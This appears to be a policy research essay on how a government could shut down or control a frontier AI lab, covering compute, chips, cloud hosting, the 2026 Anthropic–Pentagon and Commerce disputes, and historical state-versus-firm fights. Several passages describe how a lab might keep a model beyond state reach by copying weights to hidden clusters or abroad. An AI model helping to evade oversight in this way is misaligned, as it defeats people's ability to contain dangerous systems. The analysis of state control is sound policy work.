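A company would have great difficulty protecting its buildings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) examines how one state could disable another's AI project. The methods it describes include having insiders tamper with training data, attacking cooling systems or nearby power plants with malware, and, as a last resort, firing missiles.

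*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that putting a data centre underground wouldn't protect it from sabotage. Construction could take three to five times as long and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, while insiders and hackers could still get in. The paper concludes that any state seeking a monopoly on advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and calls this deterrent "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

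A host government could turn off a company's machines without sabotage, by sending officers into the building to have technicians do it. It also has leverage because the company relies on it for protection from foreign governments. A company far enough ahead to threaten its own government would alarm foreign governments too, and it has no armed forces to defend its sites. If it were in open conflict with Washington, it could be left exposed to Beijing as well.

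The trend toward bigger sites also helps the state, because officials have fewer buildings to close when a lab puts more of its computing in one place. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Chips and spare parts

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that only a few companies can make chips that run frontier models. Much of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. The US government doesn't control those factories, but it has a lot of influence over American chip designers such as Nvidia. If the designers stopped supplying a lab, the lab would be affected as soon as its next delivery was due.

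A lab that received no new chips would first lose its growth. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A lab that expected to grow that fast would have half its planned computing power after six months without new chips, and a quarter after a year.

Stopping chip sales would do little to end a dispute that had to be settled within weeks, because the lab could keep using the chips it already had. If 5% of them failed each year and the lab couldn't replace any, more than three quarters would still work after five years, though rivals would have much better ones by then.

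### Rented computers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The supplier data come from Epoch's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Lab | Computing power (H100 equivalents) | Whose computers it uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
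| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly its parent company's |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | Its own |

The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose true figure could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million. SpaceX has since started renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic was due to start using Colossus 2 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026).

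Officials could stop OpenAI or Anthropic by ordering the cloud companies that host them to suspend their accounts. A cloud company could do this within hours, without anyone entering a building, and would have little reason to risk its other business by refusing. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so these hosts would lose money and might challenge the order in court.

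Officials would have to reach every host, because a lab that lost one could move its work to another. The lab could also try to rent computers under another name, so hosts would have to check who their large customers really are. It might find computers to rent because frontier labs use only part of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. This also means that most AI computing would keep working if the government closed one lab, which is reassuring for everyone else.

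Both labs are reportedly interested in owning some of their computing hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. If a lab owned its chips, the government could no longer cut them off through a cloud host, but the chips would still need a building and electricity.

Telecoms companies could also cut a site's data connections. Customers and remote staff would lose access, but the machines inside would keep running. This would be most useful if officials feared the lab's AI might harm other computers and wanted to contain it while they decided what to do next.

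### People and money

Police can arrest executives who defy a court order, and a company may then give way, as Uber did in Paris. But a company can appoint a new chief executive, and arrests don't stop the computers. Anthropic's AI agents would continue with their current tasks if everyone in the office went home. Arrests are therefore less effective against a company with automated research than against an ordinary laboratory, where the work stops when the scientists leave.

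Arrests could also hinder officials, because the people in custody might be the only ones with the passwords or encryption keys for the lab's most sensitive systems. Officials who want to inspect a model, and not just stop it, need at least some staff to cooperate.

Cutting off a company's money would take effect more slowly than cutting off its electricity, but it would affect every part of the company. Epoch reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week. If a court froze OpenAI's accounts, the company would soon depend on its suppliers' willingness to wait for payment. Investors might hold back as soon as they heard of the dispute, before any ruling. If a company is publicly traded, the Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in its shares for up to ten business days. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are better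 protected because their parent companies earn large incomes from other businesses.

### What would be left after closing a gigawatt site

If officials closed a 1 GW site, about the size of New Carlisle today, they would shut down some 700,000 chips, assuming each uses 1.4 kW including its share of the server. Newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch expects the finished Colossus 2 to use 1,531 MW for the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s, or about 0.84 kW each. At that efficiency, a 1 GW site would do the work of about 1.2 million H100s.

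No hidden facility could replace a lab's big sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could need around 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years. Without its big sites, a lab could no longer train models on that scale, run thousands of experiments at once or serve hundreds of millions of customers.

Running one copy of a finished model takes far less. Labs don't publish the size of their best models, but if one had a trillion weights of one byte each, it would fill one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold and run it.

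| | 1 GW site | Hidden cluster | Smallest set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 700,000 | 1,000 | 16 |
| Power | 1 GW | 1.4 MW | 22 kW |
| Texas homes that use as much at peak | 250,000 | 350 | 6 |
| Copies of the model it can run | About 44,000 | 62 | 1 |

A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse, and their electricity use wouldn't stand out in a city. Sixty-two copies of a very capable model could still write legal briefs, plan a campaign or search for security holes, and each copy could work on several tasks at a time. But they would be about one seven-hundredth of the copies the site could run, and they couldn't continue the research that produced the lead. The billions of AI workers that Forethought imagines would need the big sites.

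The state can therefore take away a lab's growth, income, mass audience and nearly all of its AI workforce. It can't reliably take away the skill of a model that someone has already copied. It also can't remove what the staff know about building the next model, or what the AI has already found, such as a list of unpatched security holes, which is useful even without chips.

A hidden copy would lose its value over time because it would stop improving while rivals and open-weight models caught up. If the lab had a lead worth 30 months of ordinary progress before the shutdown, the copy would stay ahead for longer, until rivals automated their own research. This is a good reason for the state to act before the lead grows that large.

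To keep its model out of the state's reach, a lab would have to copy the weights before officers arrived. Labs restrict access to their weights to prevent theft, which would also make it harder for an executive to take them unnoticed. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that report their location, which would help officials find a hidden cluster. A lab could send its weights to a data centre abroad, but it would then depend on another government with the same physical powers.

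### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why a host government's leverage over a foreign company can grow with time. Before a mining company builds a mine, it can go to another country, and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, so the government has to offer generous terms, such as low taxes. Once the company has spent its money and the mine is profitable, the company can't move it. The original terms now look too generous, and the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the business. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

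Data centres partly fit this pattern. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 will have cost $58.0 billion when it is finished. Its owner can't move the buildings, cooling systems and power lines. It could move the chips, but it would need another site with enough electricity. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, unlike copper in the ground. If a government demanded too much, the owner could put its next generation of chips elsewhere, and the government's leverage would shrink as the existing chips lost value.

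Cloud providers, rather than OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, have put up most of the money already spent on the data centers the two labs use. A government would therefore gain leverage over Amazon or Microsoft, and through them over the lab.

Texas gained leverage over developers earlier than Vernon's account would suggest. A year before the pause, Abbott was calling his state the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he made demands of companies that had not built anything yet, the stage at which Vernon's account gives the company the upper hand. He could do this because far more companies wanted power than the grid could supply. New York also had a moratorium on data centres by then, so developers had fewer places to go.

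Model weights reverse Vernon's pattern, in which a government gains leverage over a company once the company's investment is in place. Before a training run, the lab needs chips, a site and electricity, and officials can attach conditions to each of them. After the run, the lab has weights that were expensive to produce but can be copied or moved for almost nothing. Officials who want a right to inspect a model, or a copy of its weights on government machines, should therefore ask for it when the lab or its data center host applies for power and permits.

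The lab still needs data centres to use its weights on a large scale, so Vernon's bargain applies to large-scale use but not to possession of the weights.

### What a shutdown would cost the state

The federal government has already protected a site it could have closed. The Justice Department defended xAI's turbines by pointing out that federal agencies, including the Pentagon, rely on AI tools, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Turning off a lab's models would hurt every agency that used them.

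Closing a building can also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. If Anthropic and xAI both run models at Colossus 2, an order to cut the site's power over a dispute with xAI would interrupt Anthropic's work as well.

Officials could avoid much of this damage by stopping a lab's research and leaving its products alone. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If a host suspended the research half, hospitals and agencies could keep using their existing models while the lab's progress slowed sharply. This would be easiest where the host, rather than the lab, runs the computers. The host would need to tell research from ordinary use, which is difficult when both consist of the same model answering requests. The lab could also threaten to stop maintaining its products unless it got its research computers back, and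 the government would then have to decide how long it could manage without those products.

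## Orders, contracts and export rules: Anthropic against Washington in 2026

The US government used its power over contracts and markets against Anthropic twice in 2026, without sending anyone into a data centre. The first dispute, with the Pentagon over what the military may do with Claude, is still in the courts. The second began with a Commerce Department order in June and lasted 18 days.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

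US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human decision.

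In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

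Anthropic banned Claude from using weapons on its own because it thought the model wasn't reliable enough, given what a mistake could do. It justified the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Undersecretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Officials could still reasonably worry that a supplier might object during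 the next operation.

### The ban of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. The designation bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. The act, passed in 1950, lets the president make companies put national defence orders first. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

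Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and went much further, barring any company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

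The federal government's purchasing agency and personnel office cut off Claude that same day. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within four days, and the Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks.

Hegseth signed designations under two different laws on 3 March, after the announcement. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it did not receive one determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

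### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, because challenges under the newer law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The wording of the two laws largely explains why the company won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
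| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She held that the older law targets covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that an IT supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

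She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael had warned in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon has installed it, and can't see what officers ask it. The government's lawyers did not defend Michael's claim, arguing instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. She noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

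The Pentagon had also violated the law's procedures, because it never explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as a reason for the increased risk, and the bans came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all dealings with the company.

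The judge did not say the Pentagon had to buy Claude. Her order left it free to choose any supplier it liked.

In Washington the government had to satisfy only the broader law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority of Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the exclusion. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The judges counted this training as manipulating the product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. They accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered under this law (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

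The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. In the one case Judge Lin describes in detail, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation, but the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

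Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. On the majority's reading, she warned, officials could blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced a lawful restriction they disliked. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

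The majority's reading fits the words "any person" better than a reading limited to enemies, but it barely limits the power. National Law Review points out that a software company could count as a risk simply because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The 2018 law also requires that an exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be reasonably available. The court applied the second requirement loosely, accepting that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to checking each of its uses of Claude.

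The two courts did not really disagree about what the older law means, but they did disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit attributed it to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Judge Lin's case in San Francisco also covered the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contain the clearest signs of anger at what the company had said.

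### Since the appeal ruling

The exclusion has stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products. The deadline passed around 1 September, more than three weeks before the court ruled. The delay helped the government, though slow litigation can also help a company resist a rule.

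On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's record describes a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

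Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

Michael went on CNBC that same day, one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and called the company "definitely" a supply chain risk. He said its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The restrictions he described are broader than the two bans Judge Lin describes. Either the terms on offer had changed since February or he was describing them loosely.

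### The Commerce order of 12 June

Anthropic launched two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both, citing a national security concern that it did not define, as Goldstein reported.

The Commerce Department runs the US system of export controls. Under its rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in California. An order that covers all foreign nationals therefore applies to people living in the United States as well as customers abroad.

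Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, which was the quickest way to be sure of obeying the order. A company that sells a model through apps, cloud platforms and other firms' software rarely knows the citizenship of the person making each request. It could ask customers for proof, but that would take time, and a mistake would violate the order.

Commerce eased the order on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June. The two models had been on sale for three days before the order and were then restricted for 18 days.

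The order affected Anthropic's business much more than its research. It covered access to two models, so Anthropic kept the weights and could still sell its older models. Read literally, it would also have let US-citizen staff keep using the new models internally. It would therefore have done little about a hidden research lead.

OpenAI also limited the rollout of a new model, GPT-5.6, though the government only asked it to. A request is easier for officials than an order because it needs no statute behind it and may leave a court nothing to review. It also gives the public less to examine. A company may agree because it shares the government's concern or because it expects an order if it refuses, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

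### Stopping a product is easier than changing a company's terms

These events suggest that a government can stop a product within hours or days but finds it harder to make a company change its terms.

| Government action | First effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop all federal use, 27 February | Some agencies cut off Claude the same day | 27 days, until Judge Lin's first injunction |
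| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, 27 February | Customers and partners began reviewing their contracts | 27 days, until the same injunction |
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems under § 4713, 3 March | Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove Claude | Still in force in late November |
| Commerce order, 12 June | Anthropic switched off two models for everyone | 18 days |

Anthropic kept its two bans through all of this. On 20 November Michael was still complaining about the things the company refused to do.

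The difference has a practical reason. Officials can stop an agency from using Claude by blocking a website, and they can see whether the block works. Changing what Claude will do takes skilled work by Anthropic, and officials would find it hard to tell whether the company had done that work honestly. The government argued similarly in court that even if Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms, it might secretly alter a model in advance to fit its own moral views. If so, a signed contract would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted.

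But only the contract limited how the Pentagon used the copies of Claude it already had. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Unless Claude itself refused, officers could have broken the terms without the company noticing. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's cooperation mainly for future models.

Anthropic's finances also help explain why it held out. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. It feared that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times as much. So nearly all the financial pressure came from the attempt to drive away other customers, which the court blocked after 27 days. More than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic about the measures, and one partner had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug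 Administration.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the injunction, and government lawyers cited April and June reports of this growth as evidence that the designation had done the company no real harm. Judge Lin gave the argument little weight because she had suspended the measures by then. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that investors valued the company at more than $900 billion, compared with $183 billion in September 2025. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

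Anthropic says it has still lost billions of dollars in business (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)), which could be true of a company growing this fast. Its revenue shows that it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but not that it could have survived Hegseth's ban on contractors. Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's computing, also sell services to the military. If they had obeyed the ban literally, they would have had to stop renting computers to Anthropic.

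The government also never used the Defense Production Act, its most direct way to compel a company. It is unclear whether the Act, which gives priority to defence orders, could force a company to drop its terms of use or retrain a model. The Pentagon had less reason to find out once OpenAI had signed a contract allowing use for all lawful purposes. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that cutting off contracts did not change the terms of a rich company whose other customers stayed.

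Neither dispute involved a company with superhuman AI. Anthropic had strong models, but it relied on ordinary lawyers, press statements and an offer to help the Pentagon replace it, and it obeyed the June order. These cases show how the government's tools work on a company that accepts the law, but they are weak evidence about one that would lie, stall or retaliate.

The government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model was the nearest thing to a test of superior capability. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, while the Pentagon was still trying to remove Claude. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". This fits the suggestion in Reason that Mythos made the administration less hostile.

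### The forecast of soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke had predicted something like this in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They expected the US government to extend its control over the labs step by step, using a mix of policy tools, as it came to see advanced AI as a national security issue. They thought it was unlikely to take full ownership.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits the forecast. Officials used contract terms, procurement rules, an access order and an informal request, and Anthropic reportedly placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. The government did all this without taking any shares in Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November.

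The forecast fits less well in other ways. Officials who want to control a company normally work more closely with it, for instance by paying it and giving its staff security clearances. The Pentagon had done both, and then pushed Anthropic out. The Pentagon now has less influence over Anthropic's future models than it had as a customer, although other companies have learned what can happen to a company that refuses.

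The government's control over Anthropic didn't grow steadily. A court struck down the widest measures, and Commerce withdrew its order within three weeks. One part of the executive branch excluded Anthropic while another adopted its newest model. Soft nationalization, as Cheng and Katzke describe it, would require more coordination than Washington showed. A government that saw a sudden jump in capability might coordinate better, and would probably start with the same tools.

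### Whether the government used its power rightly

The government argues that decisions about military use belong to the president, who is elected and commands the armed forces, rather than to the chief executive of an AI company, whom nobody elects. If a supplier can forbid a lawful use, it sets part of the country's military policy, and soldiers may find out in the middle of an operation that their software won't do what they need. The D.C. Circuit majority gave this argument great weight. Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage in which Katsas left the balancing of risks to the president and the defense secretary.

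This is a strong argument for buying from someone else, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so. The § 4713 exclusion also keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. This has a plausible military purpose, because a model that refuses a task inside a contractor's software could cause the same trouble as one the Pentagon bought itself. But the rule covers products used "as part of the performance" of a contract, and National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this includes a contractor's accounting or personnel software. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings had no plausible military purpose, and his own lawyers did not defend it as lawful.

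The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the government's leverage over AI companies is dangerous and larger than people had thought. The February ban supports his claim about its size. Hegseth threatened Anthropic's customers and suppliers in a social media post, and some of them began to act on the threat before any court had ruled. The danger is also hard to dismiss, because one of the uses Anthropic refused was mass surveillance of Americans. A government that can punish a supplier for refusing may get surveillance tools that Congress never debated, as long as no existing law forbids them.

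Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges joined briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. The court's opinion lists one brief for the government, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute. People choose whether to file such briefs, so the count is a poor measure of opinion, but the briefs show that some people who had run the armed forces disagreed with the Pentagon about military necessity.

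The June order is harder to judge because Commerce did not say what danger it saw. Losing access for 18 days was a minor harm if officials had found a serious weakness in the new models, but otherwise customers lost two products for no reason. Such an order is useful against a dangerous model because it takes effect quickly, but that speed also means nobody outside the government can check the reasons beforehand.

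Giving the state the power to stop a lab with a dangerous lead means accepting that officials could use the same power in a contract dispute. Courts limited the abuse in Anthropic's case, though the company waited 27 days for its first relief. Congress could remove much of the conflict by passing rules on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

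## What happened when states confronted dominant firms

Anthropic's disputes with Washington are too recent to show how a long fight between a government and a leading AI company would end. But governments have fought powerful firms for more than two centuries, and most of the older fights are over. The table compares eleven of them and gives the time from the state's first formal step, such as a lawsuit, an arrest or an act of parliament, to the outcome in the last column.

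| Firm | What made it powerful | The state's lever | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | An army, taxes from Bengal, allies in Parliament | Loans and acts of Parliament | 85 years (1773–1858) | State won and took over its territory |
| Standard Oil | Most US oil refining | Antitrust suit | 4½ years (1906–1911) | State won; 34 separate companies |
| Montgomery Ward | A national retail business in wartime | Occupation by soldiers | 1 day (April 1944) | State won and took control |
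| US steel companies | Steel for the Korean War | Seizure by presidential order | 55 days (1952) | Firms won in the Supreme Court |
| AT&T | Most US telephone service | Antitrust suit | 9 years (1974–1984) | State won; local companies became independent |
| Microsoft | Software on over 90% of personal computers | Antitrust suit | 4½ years (1998–2002) | Mixed: conduct rules, no break-up |
| Yukos | About a fifth of Russia's oil, allies in parliament | Arrests and tax claims | Over 4 years (2003–2007) | State won; liquidation |
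| Ant Group | A payment app with about a billion users | Halt to its share listing | 1 day (November 2020) | State won; restructuring followed |
| Google (search) | About 90% of US searches | Antitrust suit | Over 5 years (2020–2026) | Mixed: data sharing, no break-up; on appeal |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Antitrust suit | 5 years (2020–2025) | Firm won; on appeal |
| TikTok | About 200 million US users | Law requiring a sale or a ban | 21 months (2024–2026) | Mixed: partial sale |

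The state got what it wanted in six cases and part of it in three. The steel companies and Meta won in court, and no firm won by force, though one had an army.

### A company with an army

The East India Company is the hardest case for the view that a state can always control a domestic firm. It began in 1600 as a group of English merchants with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia, and later charters allowed it to raise troops, make peace and mint coins. It conquered Bengal in 1757 and won the right to tax the region in 1765. In 1769 Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament that the Company had 50,000 soldiers. By 1800 its forces were larger than England's, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022), which draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders.

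Parliament first gained real power over the East India Company when the Company ran out of money. In 1767 the directors had agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year in return for the state dropping its claim to Bengal's revenue. Within three years, war, corruption and Dutch tea smuggling had left the Company unable to pay. In 1772 the prime minister, Lord North, offered a £1.5 million bailout on condition that the Company accept a governor-general for its Indian territories. The directors said they would rather do without the money and asked their allies in Parliament for help. North got his governor-general in 1773, but avoided the question of who owned Bengal and left the Company's monopoly alone, because it brought Indian wealth to Britain.

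Distance made the new rules hard to enforce. Sending a letter to India and getting a reply took ten months, so officials there could start and end a war before anyone in London could respond. In 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove the governor-general, Warren Hastings. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October, saying the war he was fighting had reached a critical point.

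Hastings was also good at finding gaps in his instructions. The directors had told him to stay out of disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning the Indian states, but in 1784 he intervened in a conflict over the Mughal emperor. He argued that a ruler with so little hold on power did not count as a Country Power. That year Parliament set up a board of six commissioners to supervise the Company and banned wars of conquest. The House of Commons later impeached Hastings, but the Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial.

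Parliament took away the East India Company's powers one at a time. It ended the Company's trading business in 1833. The Company needed government troops to help defeat a rebellion by many of its Indian soldiers in 1857, and the state took over its territory the next year. Some of the Company's European soldiers protested over their terms of enlistment when they were transferred to the Crown, but nobody fought to keep the Company in power.

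The Company's army was no threat to London partly because it was on the other side of the world. Srivastava quotes a parliamentary complaint from the early 1800s that the Company's wealth would have endangered the stability of the state if it had not been so far away. The Company's directors and shareholders also lived in England, where the state could reach them, and many of its officers had families and property there.

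The political scientists Phillips and Sharman argue in *Outsourcing Empire* that accounts of this period give states too much credit. They argue that "company-states", trading firms whose charters gave them powers of war, peace and rule, drove European expansion from the seventeenth century on more than sovereign states did. Their work is good evidence that a firm can govern millions of people for generations. But the company-states ruled mostly abroad, under charters from home governments that profited from them. The 85 years in the table therefore reflect both how long Britain tolerated the Company and how well the Company resisted.

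Srivastava adds that misrule was only part of what turned Parliament against the Company. After the Company conquered Bengal, its directors stopped describing their powers as a privilege granted by the Crown and began to claim them as their own right. Politicians had lived with a powerful company for a century and a half, but they found this claim much harder to accept. US officials made a far milder version of the same complaint in 2026, when they objected to Anthropic having a say over military operations.

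### Standard Oil and AT&T

Standard Oil controlled about 90% of US oil refining by around 1880. In 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust through which John D. Rockefeller and his partners ran the business. The partners reorganised the business under the laws of New Jersey, which allowed one company to own shares in others. The federal government didn't sue until 1906, so the move helped them gain 14 years.

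The Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in May 1911. By then new oil fields and new rivals had already cut Standard's share of refining to about 65%. Its shareholders received shares in each of the 34 successor companies, and these rose so much in value that the break-up left Rockefeller richer than before.

AT&T was harder to break up because the military needed it. The company ran most of the country's telephones, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, also worked on weapons. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the two. During the Korean War the Defense Department asked for a postponement, and in 1956 the Justice Department accepted a settlement that let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license its patents and stay out of most other businesses.

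The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974. After the trial began in 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged his colleagues to drop the case, arguing that the country's strategic forces depended on AT&T's network. The attorney general had stepped aside because he had once sat on the board of an AT&T subsidiary, and his deputy had stepped aside too. That left the decision to William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, who refused to drop the case. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became independent two years later.

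The national defence argument that worked for AT&T in the 1950s failed in the 1980s. By then a different official was in charge, and competitors such as MCI had shown that other firms could provide long-distance service. AT&T's value to the military had made it hard to overrule for about a quarter of a century.

On the day AT&T settled its antitrust case, the Justice Department dropped one against IBM that it had brought under the same law almost 13 years earlier. Smaller computers had changed the industry in the meantime.

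### Two wartime seizures

Antitrust cases are slow partly because the government needs a lot of evidence about markets before it can rearrange a business. It can move much faster when it only wants control of a building.

Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to follow a government labour board's order to extend a union contract. President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the company's Chicago operations on 25 April 1944. Soldiers arrived the next day, and on 27 April two of them carried Avery out of his office. The government returned the business within two weeks, but Avery kept defying the board. In December the Army took over Ward's properties in seven cities and kept them until October 1945.

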